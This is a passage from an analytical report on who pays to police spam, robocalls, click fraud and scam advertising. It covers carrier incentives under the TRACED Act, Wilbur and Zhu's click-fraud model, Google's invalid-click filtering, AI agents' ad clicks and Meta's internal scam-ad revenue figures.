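Complaints mostly forced sellers to change banks. This was expensive, because a seller who left a bank could forfeit more than $1 million in held-back revenue and spend weeks finding a replacement, whereas replacing a blocked web address costs a few dollars. Closure was common only among sellers of counterfeit software, where 6 of 16 accounts with complaints led to no further sales, compared with 8 of 44 without. Brand owners had pursued every software network and every new account it opened. Among drug sellers, the figure was lower with complaints (13 percent) than without (18 percent). This suggests that complaints work much better when pursued relentlessly, but the samples are small and brand owners chose their targets.

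The sellers adapted. Some asked new customers for photo identification to keep out undercover buyers, and one affiliate complained that only about 10 percent of orders then went through. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes rogue payment firms that shared blacklists of suspected test purchasers. By 2016, sellers of fake luxury goods were using much bigger banks. *Spam Trail Leads to China's Three Largest Banks* (Simonite, 2016) reported that the three banks handled 97 percent of 300 test purchases. Virus Bulletin had also pointed out that much spam sells nothing directly, so closing merchant accounts does not affect it.

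### Who earns money from a robocall

A scam call from abroad usually passes through several companies. The caller buys service from an internet calling firm, which pays a wholesale carrier to pass the call along, and that carrier may pay another before the call reaches the recipient's phone company. Each charge is tiny, but these firms carry huge numbers of calls. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per call, a firm that carries 100 million calls takes in $100,000.

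The recipient's phone company is in much the same position as an email provider. It has earned little or nothing for completing most calls since reforms that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began in 2011, and the unwanted calls annoy its own subscribers. The companies earlier in the chain are paid from the caller's side. The National Association of Attorneys General's *51 attorney generals calls on FCC to require more voice service providers* describes a few carriers in the middle of the chain as largely invisible to the public. The people who answer the calls are not those carriers' customers.

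Some of these carriers are large. The Arizona Attorney General's Office announced that a group of states had told Inteliquent, Bandwidth, Lumen and Peerless to stop transmitting suspected illegal robocalls. *Attorney General Rayfield Pushes FCC to Stop Phone Companies* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 attorneys general asked the FCC to make phone companies vet the firms they do business with more carefully, so that they could no longer ignore illegal robocalls.

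The delay had legal and technical causes as well as financial ones. For decades American phone companies had a legal duty to connect calls, and the FCC relaxed it only gradually. In 2017 it allowed them to block calls from numbers that could not be genuine, and in 2019 it let them block suspected illegal calls by default. Phone companies also have less information than email providers, which can read a message before delivering it. A phone company has to decide whether to block a call before anyone has spoken, and the caller may have faked the number displayed. Blocking a lawful call by mistake can be serious too, because schools, hospitals and emergency services make robocalls.

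Robocall scams also bring in more money than spam. Public News Service (2021) quotes a consumer advocate's estimate that illegal robocalls cost Americans $3 billion a year in wasted time and $10 billion in fraud. Most of the $10 billion is money that victims give to callers. Spammers, by contrast, earn about a cent for each dollar of harm they cause, based on Reiley and Rao's figures, so robocallers can far more easily afford to pay a carrier.

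### What the TRACED Act changed

The TRACED Act of 2019 directed the FCC to make phone companies authenticate caller ID. Under the STIR/SHAKEN standard, the company where a call enters the network attaches a digital signature with a grade. An A means that the company knows the customer and knows the customer is authorized to use the number. A B means that it knows only the customer, and a C means that it received the call from elsewhere. The recipient's company checks the signature and can use it to label or block the call. Like email authentication, this identifies the sender but doesn't show that the recipient wants the message, and a scammer who rents a real number can get an A.

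The largest phone companies had to comply from 2021 and smaller ones by 2023, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Most phone companies haven't done enough to stop robocalls, report says*. Compliance has since fallen. In *Ringing in Our Fears 2025*, a report for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, Murray, Tracy and Mela (2025) found that 4,084 of 9,242 phone companies had fully installed the required software and 2,909 hadn't installed it at all.

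These counts give a company with a few hundred lines the same weight as one with a hundred million, so they understate how many calls carry a signature. BriefGlance's *Robocall Mitigation Gap Widens Between US Telecom Giants and Smaller Carriers* gives figures from TNS, a firm that sells call-protection services. In 2025, 85 percent of traffic between the largest carriers was signed, compared with 17.5 percent between smaller ones. In GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report*, a TNS manager says that smaller carriers face "a fundamentally different financial calculus". The gap fits the incentives, since the largest carriers have millions of subscribers to keep happy. But they also had the earliest deadline and the most modern networks, and older equipment drops the signature, so we can't tell from the gap how much of their effort was voluntary.

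Penalties have been weak. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) explains that the FCC can fine illegal callers but has to ask the Justice Department to collect the fines. Of nine cases the FCC referred between January 2018 and November 2023, the department actively pursued two. In 2024 the department settled for $10 million with an intermediary accused of facilitating billions of illegal calls, then suspended the payment because the company couldn't afford it. A pending bill would require voice providers to post a bond before doing business, which would put their money at stake before any harm happens and give insurers a reason to check on them.

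Robocall volume has stayed between 50 and 55 billion calls a year for five years, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*, which uses figures from YouMail, a call-blocking company. The table combines these figures with the spam counts that The Independent took from the PIRG report; the July 2026 figures in ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026); and PIRG's latest compliance figure, from a press release that Targeted News Service carried.

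| Year | All robocalls | Spam robocalls per month | Phone companies that fully comply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 52.8 billion | 2.14 billion | 47% |
| 2025 | 52.5 billion | 2.56 billion | 44% |
| 2026 | 4.35 billion (July only) | 2.13 billion (July only) | 42% |

In 2025 total robocalls fell slightly, while spam calls rose by a fifth to their highest level since 2019. If the two counts are comparable, the share of robocalls that were spam rose from about 49 percent to nearly 59 percent, then returned to 49 percent by July 2026. The total alone doesn't show either change. Enterprise Security Tech explains that YouMail extrapolates from attempted calls to its own users. YouMail's index therefore measures attempts, and it could stay flat even if phones were screening out more calls.

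Complaints are a cruder measure. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FCC received roughly 135,000 complaints about unwanted calls in 2023. They were the agency's most common consumer complaint, but they represented a tiny fraction of the calls. Losses may matter more than either. *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026), from the Detroit radio station WJR, reports that unwanted calls were declining, but that victims of scam calls had lost an average of $3,973 in the first half of 2026.

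The FCC was still adding rules in late 2026. In September it asked for comments on a scorecard that would measure how well phone providers tackle illegal calls (Keith, 2026, *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance*). In November it voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to American phone numbers. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) said the ban was also meant to prevent espionage. Seven years after the TRACED Act, the carriers that robocallers pay still need regulatory pressure to tackle illegal calls. This doesn't show that the Act failed, since nobody knows how many calls there would have been without it.

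### Tracing one message

To predict who will police a message, an assessor can trace it from sender to recipient and note who pays each firm that handles it.

| Firm | Who pays it | What an unwanted message costs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recipient's email provider | Recipients, or advertisers who want to reach them | Servers and annoyed users |
| Bulk-mailing company | The sender | Worse delivery for its other customers |
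| Spam seller's bank | The seller, at a high rate | Disputed payments, and fines if a card network acts |
| Recipient's phone company | The recipient | Complaints and lost subscribers |
| Firm where the robocall starts | The caller | Little, unless a regulator disconnects it |
| Wholesale carrier | The previous company in the chain | Little, unless a regulator or a large carrier objects |

The assessor asks whether each firm gains or loses money from the message. Firms that lose money are the ones likely to block it, provided they can recognize it and are allowed to refuse it. The recipient's phone company had an incentive to block robocalls long before it had either the caller authentication or the legal freedom to do so.

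It also matters whether the firms that bear the cost can pass it back towards the sender. Gmail does this when it penalizes a bulk-mailing company for one bad customer, which leads the company to police its customers too. A seller's bank also passes the cost back when it withholds the seller's revenue, but this makes the bank more willing to keep the seller as a customer. If an AI agent sends the messages, the AI provider is on the sender's side, because the sender pays for the model. Whether the provider behaves like a bulk-mailing company or a wholesale carrier depends on whether anyone closer to the recipient can penalize it for what its customers send.

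### Why blocked counts mislead

Firms like to report how much they have blocked. Kumaran reports that Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. If the filter catches 99.9 percent of them, about 15 million get through each day; at 99.5 percent, about 75 million do. Users would receive five times as much spam in the second case, even though Gmail blocked the same number of emails.

The number of spam messages a provider blocks can rise even as its service gets worse. Suppose spammers send 10 billion messages one year and the filter stops 99.9 percent, so 10 million reach users. The next year they send 20 billion and the filter stops 99.8 percent. The provider can announce that it blocked about twice as many messages, but its users receive 40 million, four times as many as before.

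Counts of punished companies have the same weakness. Murray and colleagues reported that the FCC shut down 1,400 violators in 2025, the year spam robocalls reached a six-year high.

A catch rate is better than a count, but to calculate it, a provider must use user reports and its own samples to estimate how much spam it missed. An outsider could estimate prevalence more closely by opening a few hundred ordinary accounts with each of several providers, using them normally for some months and measuring the share of spam in each inbox.

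## When the paying customer is the victim: click fraud

When someone clicks on a search advertisement with no interest in the product, the advertiser pays and the search engine earns money. Unlike an email provider that blocks spam, a search engine that refuses to bill for a worthless click gives up revenue. Search engines still filter clicks because the victims are their paying customers, many of whom can count how many clicks turn into sales.

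### Two ways to cheat

In pay-per-click advertising, an advertiser chooses a search phrase, sets the most it will pay for a click and sets a daily budget. The search engine ranks the competing ads by their bids and by how often people click on them. *The Lane's Gifts v. Google Report*, Alexander Tuzhilin's 2006 review of Google's defences, describes an accounting firm that bids up to $10 a click on "tax return" and spends at most $100 a day. If each click costs the full $10, ten clicks use up the budget and the ad disappears until the next day.

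A rival can therefore stop the firm's ad from showing for the rest of the day by clicking on it ten times. The rival's ad then moves up the page, often at a lower price because the rival has one fewer bidder to beat.

In the other kind of fraud, the fraudster earns money directly. Google also places ads on other people's websites and shares the revenue with the owners, known as publishers. A publisher can earn money by clicking the ads on its own site, or by having a network of infected computers do it. Tuzhilin thought dishonest publishers were a more serious problem for Google than advertisers' dishonest rivals. Most of the trouble came from small sites such as blogs rather than big newspapers, which had reputations to protect.

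Google calls any click made without genuine interest "invalid", even if nobody meant to cheat. The second click of an accidental double-click, for example, is invalid but not fraudulent.

A search engine earns money from every invalid click it fails to catch. In 2006 Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, said that advertisers would lower their bids once they noticed the bad clicks, so there was "a perfect economic solution, which is to let it happen". A year earlier his chief financial officer had warned that click fraud could threaten the company's business model. In *Click Fraud*, Wilbur and Zhu (2009) worked out when a search engine gains by allowing some click fraud.

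### When advertisers know how many clicks are invalid

In Wilbur and Zhu's model, two advertisers bid for one advertising slot, and the winner pays the loser's bid for each click. Suppose a real click is worth $1 to each advertiser and 80 real customers click every day. Without fraud, both bid $1, and the search engine earns $80 a day.

Now add 20 invalid clicks a day that everybody knows about. Only 80 of every 100 clicks are real, so the average click is worth 80 cents and both advertisers bid 80 cents. The engine bills for 100 clicks and still earns $80. With n real clicks worth v each and r invalid ones,

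bid = v × n / (n + r), so revenue = bid × (n + r) = v × n.

The number of invalid clicks drops out. Advertisers lose nothing either, because they pay for more clicks at a lower price.

The engine's revenue stays the same, but Wilbur and Zhu note that its profit may fall because it pays publishers for clicks on their sites. Suppose the 80 real clicks happen on the engine's own results page, the 20 invalid ones happen on publishers' sites, and publishers keep 70 percent of the revenue from their clicks. The engine then pays fraudsters $11.20 and keeps $68.80. Once advertisers have adjusted their bids, the fraudulent publishers are in effect stealing from the search engine.

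Advertisers who underestimate the fraud don't adjust enough. If they believed that all 100 clicks were real, they would pay $100 for customers worth $80, and the engine would profit until they found out.

### When advertisers have to guess

Invalid clicks usually arrive unpredictably. Suppose there are none on three days out of four and 80 on the fourth, so the average is still 20 a day. The results of Wilbur and Zhu's equations then depend on how closely the two advertisers compete.

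| Situation | Price per click | Clicks billed per day, on average | Search engine's daily revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No invalid clicks | $1.00 | 80 | $80 |
| 20 invalid clicks every day | $0.80 | 100 | $80 |
| 80 invalid clicks one day in four, evenly matched bidders | $0.75 | 80 | $60 |
| 80 invalid clicks one day in four, one bidder far ahead | $0.875 | 100 | $87.50 |

Evenly matched advertisers protect themselves by setting tight budgets. The winner pays for at most 80 clicks, so on a day when half the clicks are fraudulent, its ad disappears after 40 real customers. The loser then takes over the slot, and in the model it pays nothing because nobody else is bidding. This makes both advertisers less eager to win, and the price falls to 75 cents. A third bidder would probably reduce the engine's loss, but the engine would still have a good reason to filter out fraudulent clicks.

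In the last row, a real click is worth $3 to one advertiser and $1 to the other. The first might be a hotel chain bidding on its own name, which makes so much from each customer that it never wants its ad to disappear, even on a day when half the clicks are worthless. Its rival bids 87.5 cents because it could limit its losses with a budget if it won. The hotel chain pays that price for every click, which comes to $70 on an ordinary day and $140 on a bad one. The search engine earns $7.50 a day more than it would without fraud.

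A search engine run only for revenue would therefore filter clicks strictly on ads for generic phrases such as "cheap hotel" and less strictly on ads for brand names. Wilbur and Zhu didn't test whether any search engine does this. They also found that when an ad's ranking depends on how often people click it, fraud can raise or lower revenue even if advertisers know exactly how much fraud there is.

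They doubt that competition between search engines would solve click fraud, since an advertiser that profits from clicks on two engines will buy from both. But if the advertiser could tell which engine had more fraud, it would bid less there.

### Why filtering can still pay

Other economists have found a clearer case for filtering. Asdemir, Yurtseven and Yahya (2008), in *An Economic Model of Click Fraud in Publisher Networks*, model a search engine that needs honest publishers as well as advertisers. Counting too few clicks as invalid would have a harmful effect on how publishers and advertisers behave, which deters the engine from doing so. They conclude that better filtering benefits engines, publishers and advertisers, so engines have a reason to invest in it. Mungamuru and Weis (2008), in *Competition and Fraud in Online Advertising Markets*, also find that advertising networks have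 an incentive to fight fraud aggressively.

These results are compatible with Wilbur and Zhu's, because a search engine may gain from good filters across its whole network and still lose money by applying them strictly to a particular brand name.

Google's billing rules make filtering cheaper than it seems. According to Google's *About invalid traffic*, when the company catches an invalid click before the end of the month, it returns the cost to the advertiser's budget and tries to spend it on valid clicks. PPC Land quotes Per Bjorke, who manages ad traffic quality at Google, telling advertisers that money wasted on invalid traffic could have bought them real users. If an advertiser always spends its full budget, Google can earn the same money from valid clicks and loses little by discarding the invalid one. But the hotel chain already buys every click it can get, so Google has nothing else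 to sell it and loses the revenue. Advertisers like this are also the ones from whom fraud is profitable in Wilbur and Zhu's model.

Besides filtering clicks, an ad network can adjust what it pays publishers. In *An Economic Analysis of Online Ad Fraud Deterrence*, Chen, Kumar and Ray model a network that chooses both how strict its detection is and how much it pays publishers. In their model, as fraud and detection become more sophisticated, the network has to be stricter and may sometimes have to pay publishers more. They also find that strict laws against malicious publishers can fail to reduce fraudulent traffic.

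### Lane's Gifts v. Google

Advertisers sued Google over invalid clicks in 2005, in *Lane's Gifts v. Google*. Google settled for $90 million in July 2006, according to Wilbur and Zhu. Tuzhilin, a professor at New York University, had to decide whether Google's efforts against invalid clicks were reasonable.

He visited Google three times, interviewed more than a dozen members of its Click Quality team, read internal documents and watched investigators at work. The team had about a dozen engineers and two dozen investigators. Its software first discarded clicks that matched simple rules. Slower programs then searched for suspicious patterns over longer periods and alerted the investigators, who also dealt with advertisers' complaints. When Google expelled a publisher, it refunded advertisers for every click on that site over a certain period, including the valid ones.

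These defences had developed slowly. Google introduced pay-per-click ads in February 2002 with three filters and added no more for about a year and a half. Until March 2005 it also charged for both clicks of a double-click. Tuzhilin couldn't see why that policy had lasted so long, since a second click within a fraction of a second can't make a sale more likely. Ending it cost Google a "noticeable" amount of revenue, which managers discussed beforehand. He found only one other case of business influence, when a business unit asked the team to review a blocked internet address because an important customer was using it. Otherwise the engineers set the filters without input from the finance department.

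Tuzhilin concluded that Google's efforts against click fraud were reasonable, but the evidence was indirect. When Google added a new filter, the older ones had already caught at least 97 percent of the clicks it flagged. Complaints from advertisers had risen sharply since late 2004, while refunds had barely changed. Advertisers got almost as many sales per dollar from ads on publishers' sites as from ads on Google's own pages.

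Most of this evidence also has an explanation less favorable to Google. Refunds might have stayed flat because Google had become less willing to grant them, although Tuzhilin didn't think so after watching the investigators. A new filter might catch little because it misses the same fraudulent clicks as the old ones. The sales figures seem to me the most convincing because they measure what advertisers care about.

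Nobody knew how many invalid clicks got through. Whether a click is valid often depends on the person's intent, which a server log doesn't record. Google had no sample of clicks known to be valid or invalid, so it couldn't calculate its error rate. Tuzhilin thought Google could have built such a sample, with difficulty. He dismissed the fraud rates in the business press as "guesstimates at best". Google also couldn't explain its decisions about individual clicks without teaching fraudsters how to avoid detection, so advertisers couldn't check their bills.

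Tuzhilin saw Google's internal figures on what filtering cost. The revenue Google gave up was insignificant next to what it could lose if advertisers stopped trusting it. In the earlier calculation's terms, L was much larger than p. But he drew on data from the previous 12 to 18 months, when Google already faced lawsuits, and he listed legal risk among Google's reasons to act. Google stopped charging for double-clicks in the same year advertisers sued. His report is good evidence that filtering made commercial sense for Google, but weaker evidence that Google would have filtered as carefully without the threat of legal action.

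### How an advertiser can check

Advertisers can estimate the share of invalid clicks without the search engine's help, using a method described in *Measuring and Fingerprinting Click-Spam in Ad Networks* (Dave, Guha and Zhang, 2012). The advertiser sends some visitors straight to its website and others to a page with a small obstacle, such as an extra link to click. People who want the product are more likely to continue. The advertiser also runs an ad made of random words, which hardly anyone would click on deliberately, to estimate how many uninterested visitors get past the obstacle.

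Suppose 340 visitors get past it and, judging by the nonsense ad, 40 of them had no interest. If 30 of the other 300 buy something, the purchase rate among interested visitors is about 10 percent. Now suppose 80 of the 1,000 visitors who went straight to the website also bought something. At the same rate, about 800 of the 1,000 were interested, so about 20 percent of the clicks were invalid.

The researchers tried this on ten advertising networks with 216 ads, which attracted 85,000 clicks. They had nothing to sell, so they mostly counted visitors who stayed for at least five seconds and moved the mouse, instead of counting buyers. For search ads on Google and Bing, their estimates were close to the share of clicks the companies had declined to bill. This is encouraging but partly circular, because to test the method, the researchers had assumed that those two companies filtered well.

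Mobile ads did much worse. One network charged for over a third of the clicks, although more than 95 percent of visitors left within a second. On another, people clicked the nonsense ad about as often as the real one, and the network billed for most of the clicks. The mobile samples were small, and the researchers called the data inconclusive.

An advertiser needs about 25 buyers for a stable estimate. A shop that makes three sales a week from its ads would need to wait two months, and by then the fraud might have changed. Large advertisers can therefore check for fraud much more easily than small ones, which benefit from those checks only if the network filters everybody's clicks the same way.

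Google now tells advertisers more than it did in 2006. Sharma (2026) announced in November, in *We’re introducing a new transparency tool for invalid traffic in Google Ads*, that advertisers could see for the first time how much money Google's filters had saved them, alongside any credits for invalid clicks caught after billing. Wilbur and Zhu had recommended a neutral auditor, and an independent firm now audits the filters every year. But Google still won't say which clicks it rejected, and the new figures cover only the invalid clicks it caught.

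Outside estimates for 2026 vary with the type of ad. *Education brands bidding on rival names face 9.3% invalid clicks, Lunio finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the invalid share in education advertising rose from 4.08 percent in late 2025 to 5.42 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The share was 9.3 percent for ads aimed at people searching for a competitor. Lunio sells protection against invalid clicks, so it has an incentive to report high rates. Google says that outside tools often flag clicks it has already removed from the bill.

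### Bots and resale chains in display advertising

Display ads, the banners and boxes on ordinary websites, are harder to check than search ads. Advertisers often pay for every thousand times an ad appears, and many hope to build a brand rather than make a sale that day. An agency, a buying service, an exchange and a reseller may stand between the advertiser and the website, and each typically earns more when more ads appear. An advertiser with disappointing results can't easily tell which of them to blame. Chen and colleagues point out that even within one network, advertisers have little control over where their ads appear.

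Invalid clicks are also more common outside Google's search page. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ad Network Invalid Clicks Report* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 550 million clicks on shopping ads in late 2025. Google's display network had the highest share of invalid clicks, while the partner sites that show its search ads had the highest share of fraudulent clicks.

Some buyers and sellers of advertising hire verification firms to detect bots, but these firms make mistakes. Adalytics, an advertising technology company, examined how a tool from the verification firm Integral Ad Science classified known bots. Some of the bots identify themselves and have been on an industry list since 2013, yet the tool labelled 17 percent of their visits as human. For bots that didn't identify themselves, the figure was 77 percent.

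The Media Rating Council, an industry body that accredits verification firms, including this one, responded in *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025). It stressed that its rules concern whether traffic is valid and do not use the word "fraud", because it isn't always possible to establish intent. Advertisers also don't necessarily pay for ads that bots load, since a network can remove the charge afterwards. The audit therefore shows that a paid detector missed many bots, but not how much money advertisers lost.

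More disclosure might make the chain easier to police. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Issues Final Digital Advertising Auction Transparency Standards* (2026) sets out what sellers should disclose about their auctions. That would help an advertiser trace bad results to one seller and take its money elsewhere. A search advertiser can already do this by lowering a bid.

### Clicks by AI agents

An AI agent that shops for a real person doesn't fit the existing rules. Google's guide for advertisers lists bots that imitate human browsing as invalid traffic. *Invalid traffic*, Google's rules for publishers, requires genuine user interest and bars automated clicking tools. When an agent opens a shoe ad because its user wants shoes, the click reflects genuine interest but is also automated.

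Neither Google's guide for advertisers nor the industry standards settle the matter. The guide doesn't mention AI agents. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Existing Guidance on AI Use in Media Measurement* (July 2026) acknowledges that agentic AI needs additional requirements. Radio Ink's *MRC Moves to Set AI Standards for Audio Measurement* reports that the council will write these in a second stage.

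Ad networks may be billing for agents' clicks without having decided to. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT Atlas browser could drain ad budgets by mimicking human clicks* relays a software company's warning that clicks by OpenAI's browser can look identical to a person's. It is unclear how often agents click on ads. Rijo (2026), in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*, reports October 2026 figures from HUMAN, a bot-detection firm. Agents from Meta and OpenAI made 89 percent of agent requests, and 85 percent of agent requests went to product and search pages. People shop on those pages, but the figures don't count clicks on ads.

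Even honest agents could make clicks less valuable. Suppose a person opens two ads before buying something, and an agent opens ten to compare prices. An agent's click is worth a fifth as much to advertisers as a person's. If half of all shoppers switched to agents, every two sales would take 12 clicks instead of four, and the average click would be worth a third as much as before. Advertisers who knew this would cut their bids by two-thirds. If they had to guess how many clicks came from agents, they would face the same uncertainty as with fraud, and the search engine might gain or lose from it.

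Agents would also help fraudsters. A rival could tell an agent to read reviews, compare sizes and leave without buying. This would look much more like shopping than a script that clicks ten times in a row, so filters that look for odd behaviour would struggle to detect it. An advertiser that tracks its sales would still notice that it was paying more for each sale, though it might not know why.

Google's position is awkward because it now supplies agents as well as advertising. Consumer Reports' *AI News & Marketplace Roundup* notes that Google has released a version of Chrome that can act for the user. Google could therefore send an agent to an ad and bill the advertiser for the visit. It should at least be able to recognize its own agents, and could let advertisers bid separately for clicks from those agents. Wilbur and Zhu proposed something similar for people, with separate bids for clicks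 from identified and anonymous users.

Advertisers could instead pay only when a click leads to a sale, so clicks from bots and from agents that browse without buying would cost them nothing. But advertisers would then have a reason to hide sales from the search engine, which would have to start checking on them.

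## When the paying customer is the abuser: scam advertising

In scam advertising, the platform earns its money from the fraudster, who is the advertiser, and the victims are users who pay it nothing. This differs from click fraud, where the advertiser is the victim.

The most detailed evidence concerns Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In November and December 2025 Reuters published a series about internal documents that Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety staff had written over about four years. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the stories along with Meta's replies. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective view that distorted the company's approach to scams. Because leaked documents are only a selection, they are better evidence of what Meta's staff measured than of everything its managers decided.

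### What the scam ads earned

In late 2024 Meta's staff projected that 10.1 percent of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, such as illegal casinos and prohibited medical products. A narrower estimate covered only "higher risk" scam ads, which show clear signs of fraud. Meta showed users 15 billion of these a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them.

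Stone called the 10.1 percent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said Meta later found that the true number was lower because the estimate had counted many legitimate ads, but he declined to give the new number. He added that Meta had made the estimate to check its planned spending on fighting fraud, and that it then spent the money. According to Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*, Meta put fraud at less than 10 percent of revenue. These replies mostly concern the $16 billion estimate. The objection about overcounting applies less to the $7 billion estimate, which leaves out the doubtful cases.

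Meta showed 15 billion higher-risk scam ads a day, or about 5.5 trillion a year, so it earned roughly 0.13 cents per showing. This is p in the earlier calculation, and removing the ads pays only if each showing loses Meta more than 0.13 cents of other business. In total, the ads would have to drive away nearly 5 percent of Meta's legitimate revenue before Meta lost money on them.

The threshold is lower than that, because another advertiser would take the scammer's place. Suppose a scammer would pay $12 for a thousand showings, two honest shops would pay $10 and $9, and the winner pays the runner-up's bid. The scammer wins and pays $10. Without the scammer, the first shop wins and pays $9, so banning the scammer costs Meta $1, not $10. If every auction were like this, scam ads would lose Meta money once they reduced its legitimate revenue by about half a percent.

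A scammer who loses the auction can also raise Meta's income. If a shop bids $12, a scammer $10 and a second shop $9, the winning shop pays $1 more than it would have without the scammer. Santa Clara County, California, which sued Meta in May 2026, makes a similar complaint. *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution Taking On Meta’s Role* (2026), by Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann, a law firm that represents the county, alleges that scam ads flood the auctions and raise costs for small businesses.

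Meta's staff weighed the revenue from scam ads against expected fines of up to $1 billion. According to a document from November 2024, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that "present higher legal risk", such as those that impersonate a brand or public figure, and this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators. Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent, rather than voluntarily vet advertisers more thoroughly, according to the same document. Stone denied that this was company policy and said Meta fought scams because neither its users nor legitimate advertisers wanted them.

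That motive did affect which scams Meta tackled. In 2022 the company classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem and told staff to concentrate on fraudsters who posed as celebrities or major brands. According to one document, these scams could reduce revenue by upsetting advertisers and public figures. A user who lost money to a fake investment had much less effect on Meta's income than a brand that bought ads.

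### Bans, strikes and surcharges

Meta's automated systems estimate the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster. According to the documents, the company banned an advertiser only if that probability was at least 95 percent.

Let S be what Meta gains by banning a real scammer, H what it loses by banning an honest advertiser, and q the probability of fraud. A ban is worthwhile when

q × S > (1 − q) × H.

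A threshold of 95 percent is therefore right for a company that loses 19 times as much from a mistaken ban as it gains from a correct one. We can't tell from the threshold alone whether such a company values its honest advertisers very highly or gains very little by removing scammers. Either way, if 100 advertisers each had an 80 percent chance of being fraudsters, Meta would keep about 80 scammers to avoid banning about 20 honest businesses.

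Fear of false positives can't fully explain this, because a company doesn't have to ban a suspicious advertiser to act. It could ask for proof of identity before showing any more of the advertiser's ads, which would inconvenience an honest business without ruining it.

Meta also didn't block a small advertiser until it had flagged them for financial fraud at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes and stayed open. The gap may reflect favouritism towards big spenders, but large accounts also run more ads. A company that runs 50,000 honest ads would collect 500 strikes if Meta's systems wrongly flagged 1 percent of them. An assessor would want the number of strikes per ad, which the stories don't give.

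When likely scammers fell below the 95 percent threshold, Meta charged them more to win its ad auctions, a practice it called "penalty bids". Hua and Spier's model implies that this gives Meta more reason to keep a detected misuser. The documents describe the financial effect on Meta as mixed, since it would sell fewer scam ads but earn more from each. For example, if a 25 percent surcharge led suspects to buy 30 percent fewer ads, Meta's income from them would fall by only 12.5 percent.

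Stone said the surcharge was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower overall ad revenue. If so, Meta gave up some revenue, which counts against the idea that it designed the surcharge to profit from fraud. But it probably gave up less than it would have by banning the same advertisers.

In 2024, Meta found that more than half of the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules against deceptive practices. Instead of banning the company, Meta charged it more. Meta said it later cut ties with the company but did not say when. Reuters tried to visit the advertiser's listed headquarters and found that the address did not exist.

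Stone also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent worldwide in 18 months, and that Meta had so far removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025. A fall that large probably reflects some real improvement, but people also stop reporting when nobody responds. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of them. Those reports were about messages, not ads, but users who got no answer may not have bothered to report ads.

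### The crackdown on Chinese advertisers

China bans its citizens from using Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise there to people abroad. These companies spent $18.4 billion with Meta in 2024, more than a tenth of its revenue. Meta calculated that 19 percent of this money came from ads for scams, gambling, pornography and other banned content. Most of the fraud came from small and medium-sized businesses, not from the retailers Shein and Temu, Meta's two largest advertisers.

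Meta sells most of its Chinese ads through 11 large agencies and pays them a commission of about 10 percent. When its software flags an ad from one of these agencies, the ad keeps running until an employee reviews it, which can take days and may never happen. Staff noted that the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience. The agencies also share their accounts with smaller resellers, so Meta often doesn't know who is buying the ads.

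In 2024 Meta set up a team to deal with the problem. In the second half of the year, banned ads fell from 19 to 9 percent of its Chinese revenue. If legitimate spending stayed the same, the drop reduced Meta's revenue by about $2 billion a year.

Meta then asked the team to pause. One document attributes this to an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", meaning chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. Meta disbanded the team and lifted its freeze on new Chinese agencies. The new agencies brought in ads worth $240 million a year, half of which broke Meta's safety rules. By mid-2025, banned ads had risen back to about 16 percent of Chinese revenue.

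Stone gave a different account. He said the team had always been temporary, that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. He also said that Meta had reimposed the freeze on new agencies in late 2024 because so many of them broke the rules, and that its systems had blocked or removed 46 million ads from Chinese partners in 18 months, usually before anyone saw them.

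Even on Stone's account, Meta seems to have had the technical ability to do more, since its staff halved the share of banned ads within months. The episode isn't a clean experiment, because fraudsters may have learned to evade the new methods and other rules changed at the same time. But in February 2025 managers gave up the goal of making Chinese ads as clean as ads from other countries, and aimed only to "maintain the % of global harm" from China. Stone said they did this to focus resources on the most serious harms worldwide.

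In May 2025, staff found 800 accounts that had spent $28 million on rule-breaking ads the month before. Most of the spending came from accounts that had the agencies' protections. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, another said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The team proposed closing accounts responsible for only $2.8 million of that spending, and wanted to check first that colleagues working on ad growth wouldn't object. Stone said these numbers weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

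### A cap on lost revenue

The growth team's possible objection was part of a wider constraint. According to a document from February 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of its revenue in the first half of the year. Meta earned about $90 billion in that period, so the cap was about $135 million. The cap included revenue lost from blocking honest ads by mistake as well as from blocking scams.

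| Ads | Revenue per half year | Compared with the cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cap itself | $135 million | 1 |
| Rule-breaking ads from the 800 Chinese accounts | $168 million | 1.2 times |
| Four fraudulent campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 | $402 million | 3 times |
| Banned ads removed in the 2024 China crackdown | About $1 billion | 7 times |
| Scam ads of higher legal risk | $3.5 billion | 26 times |

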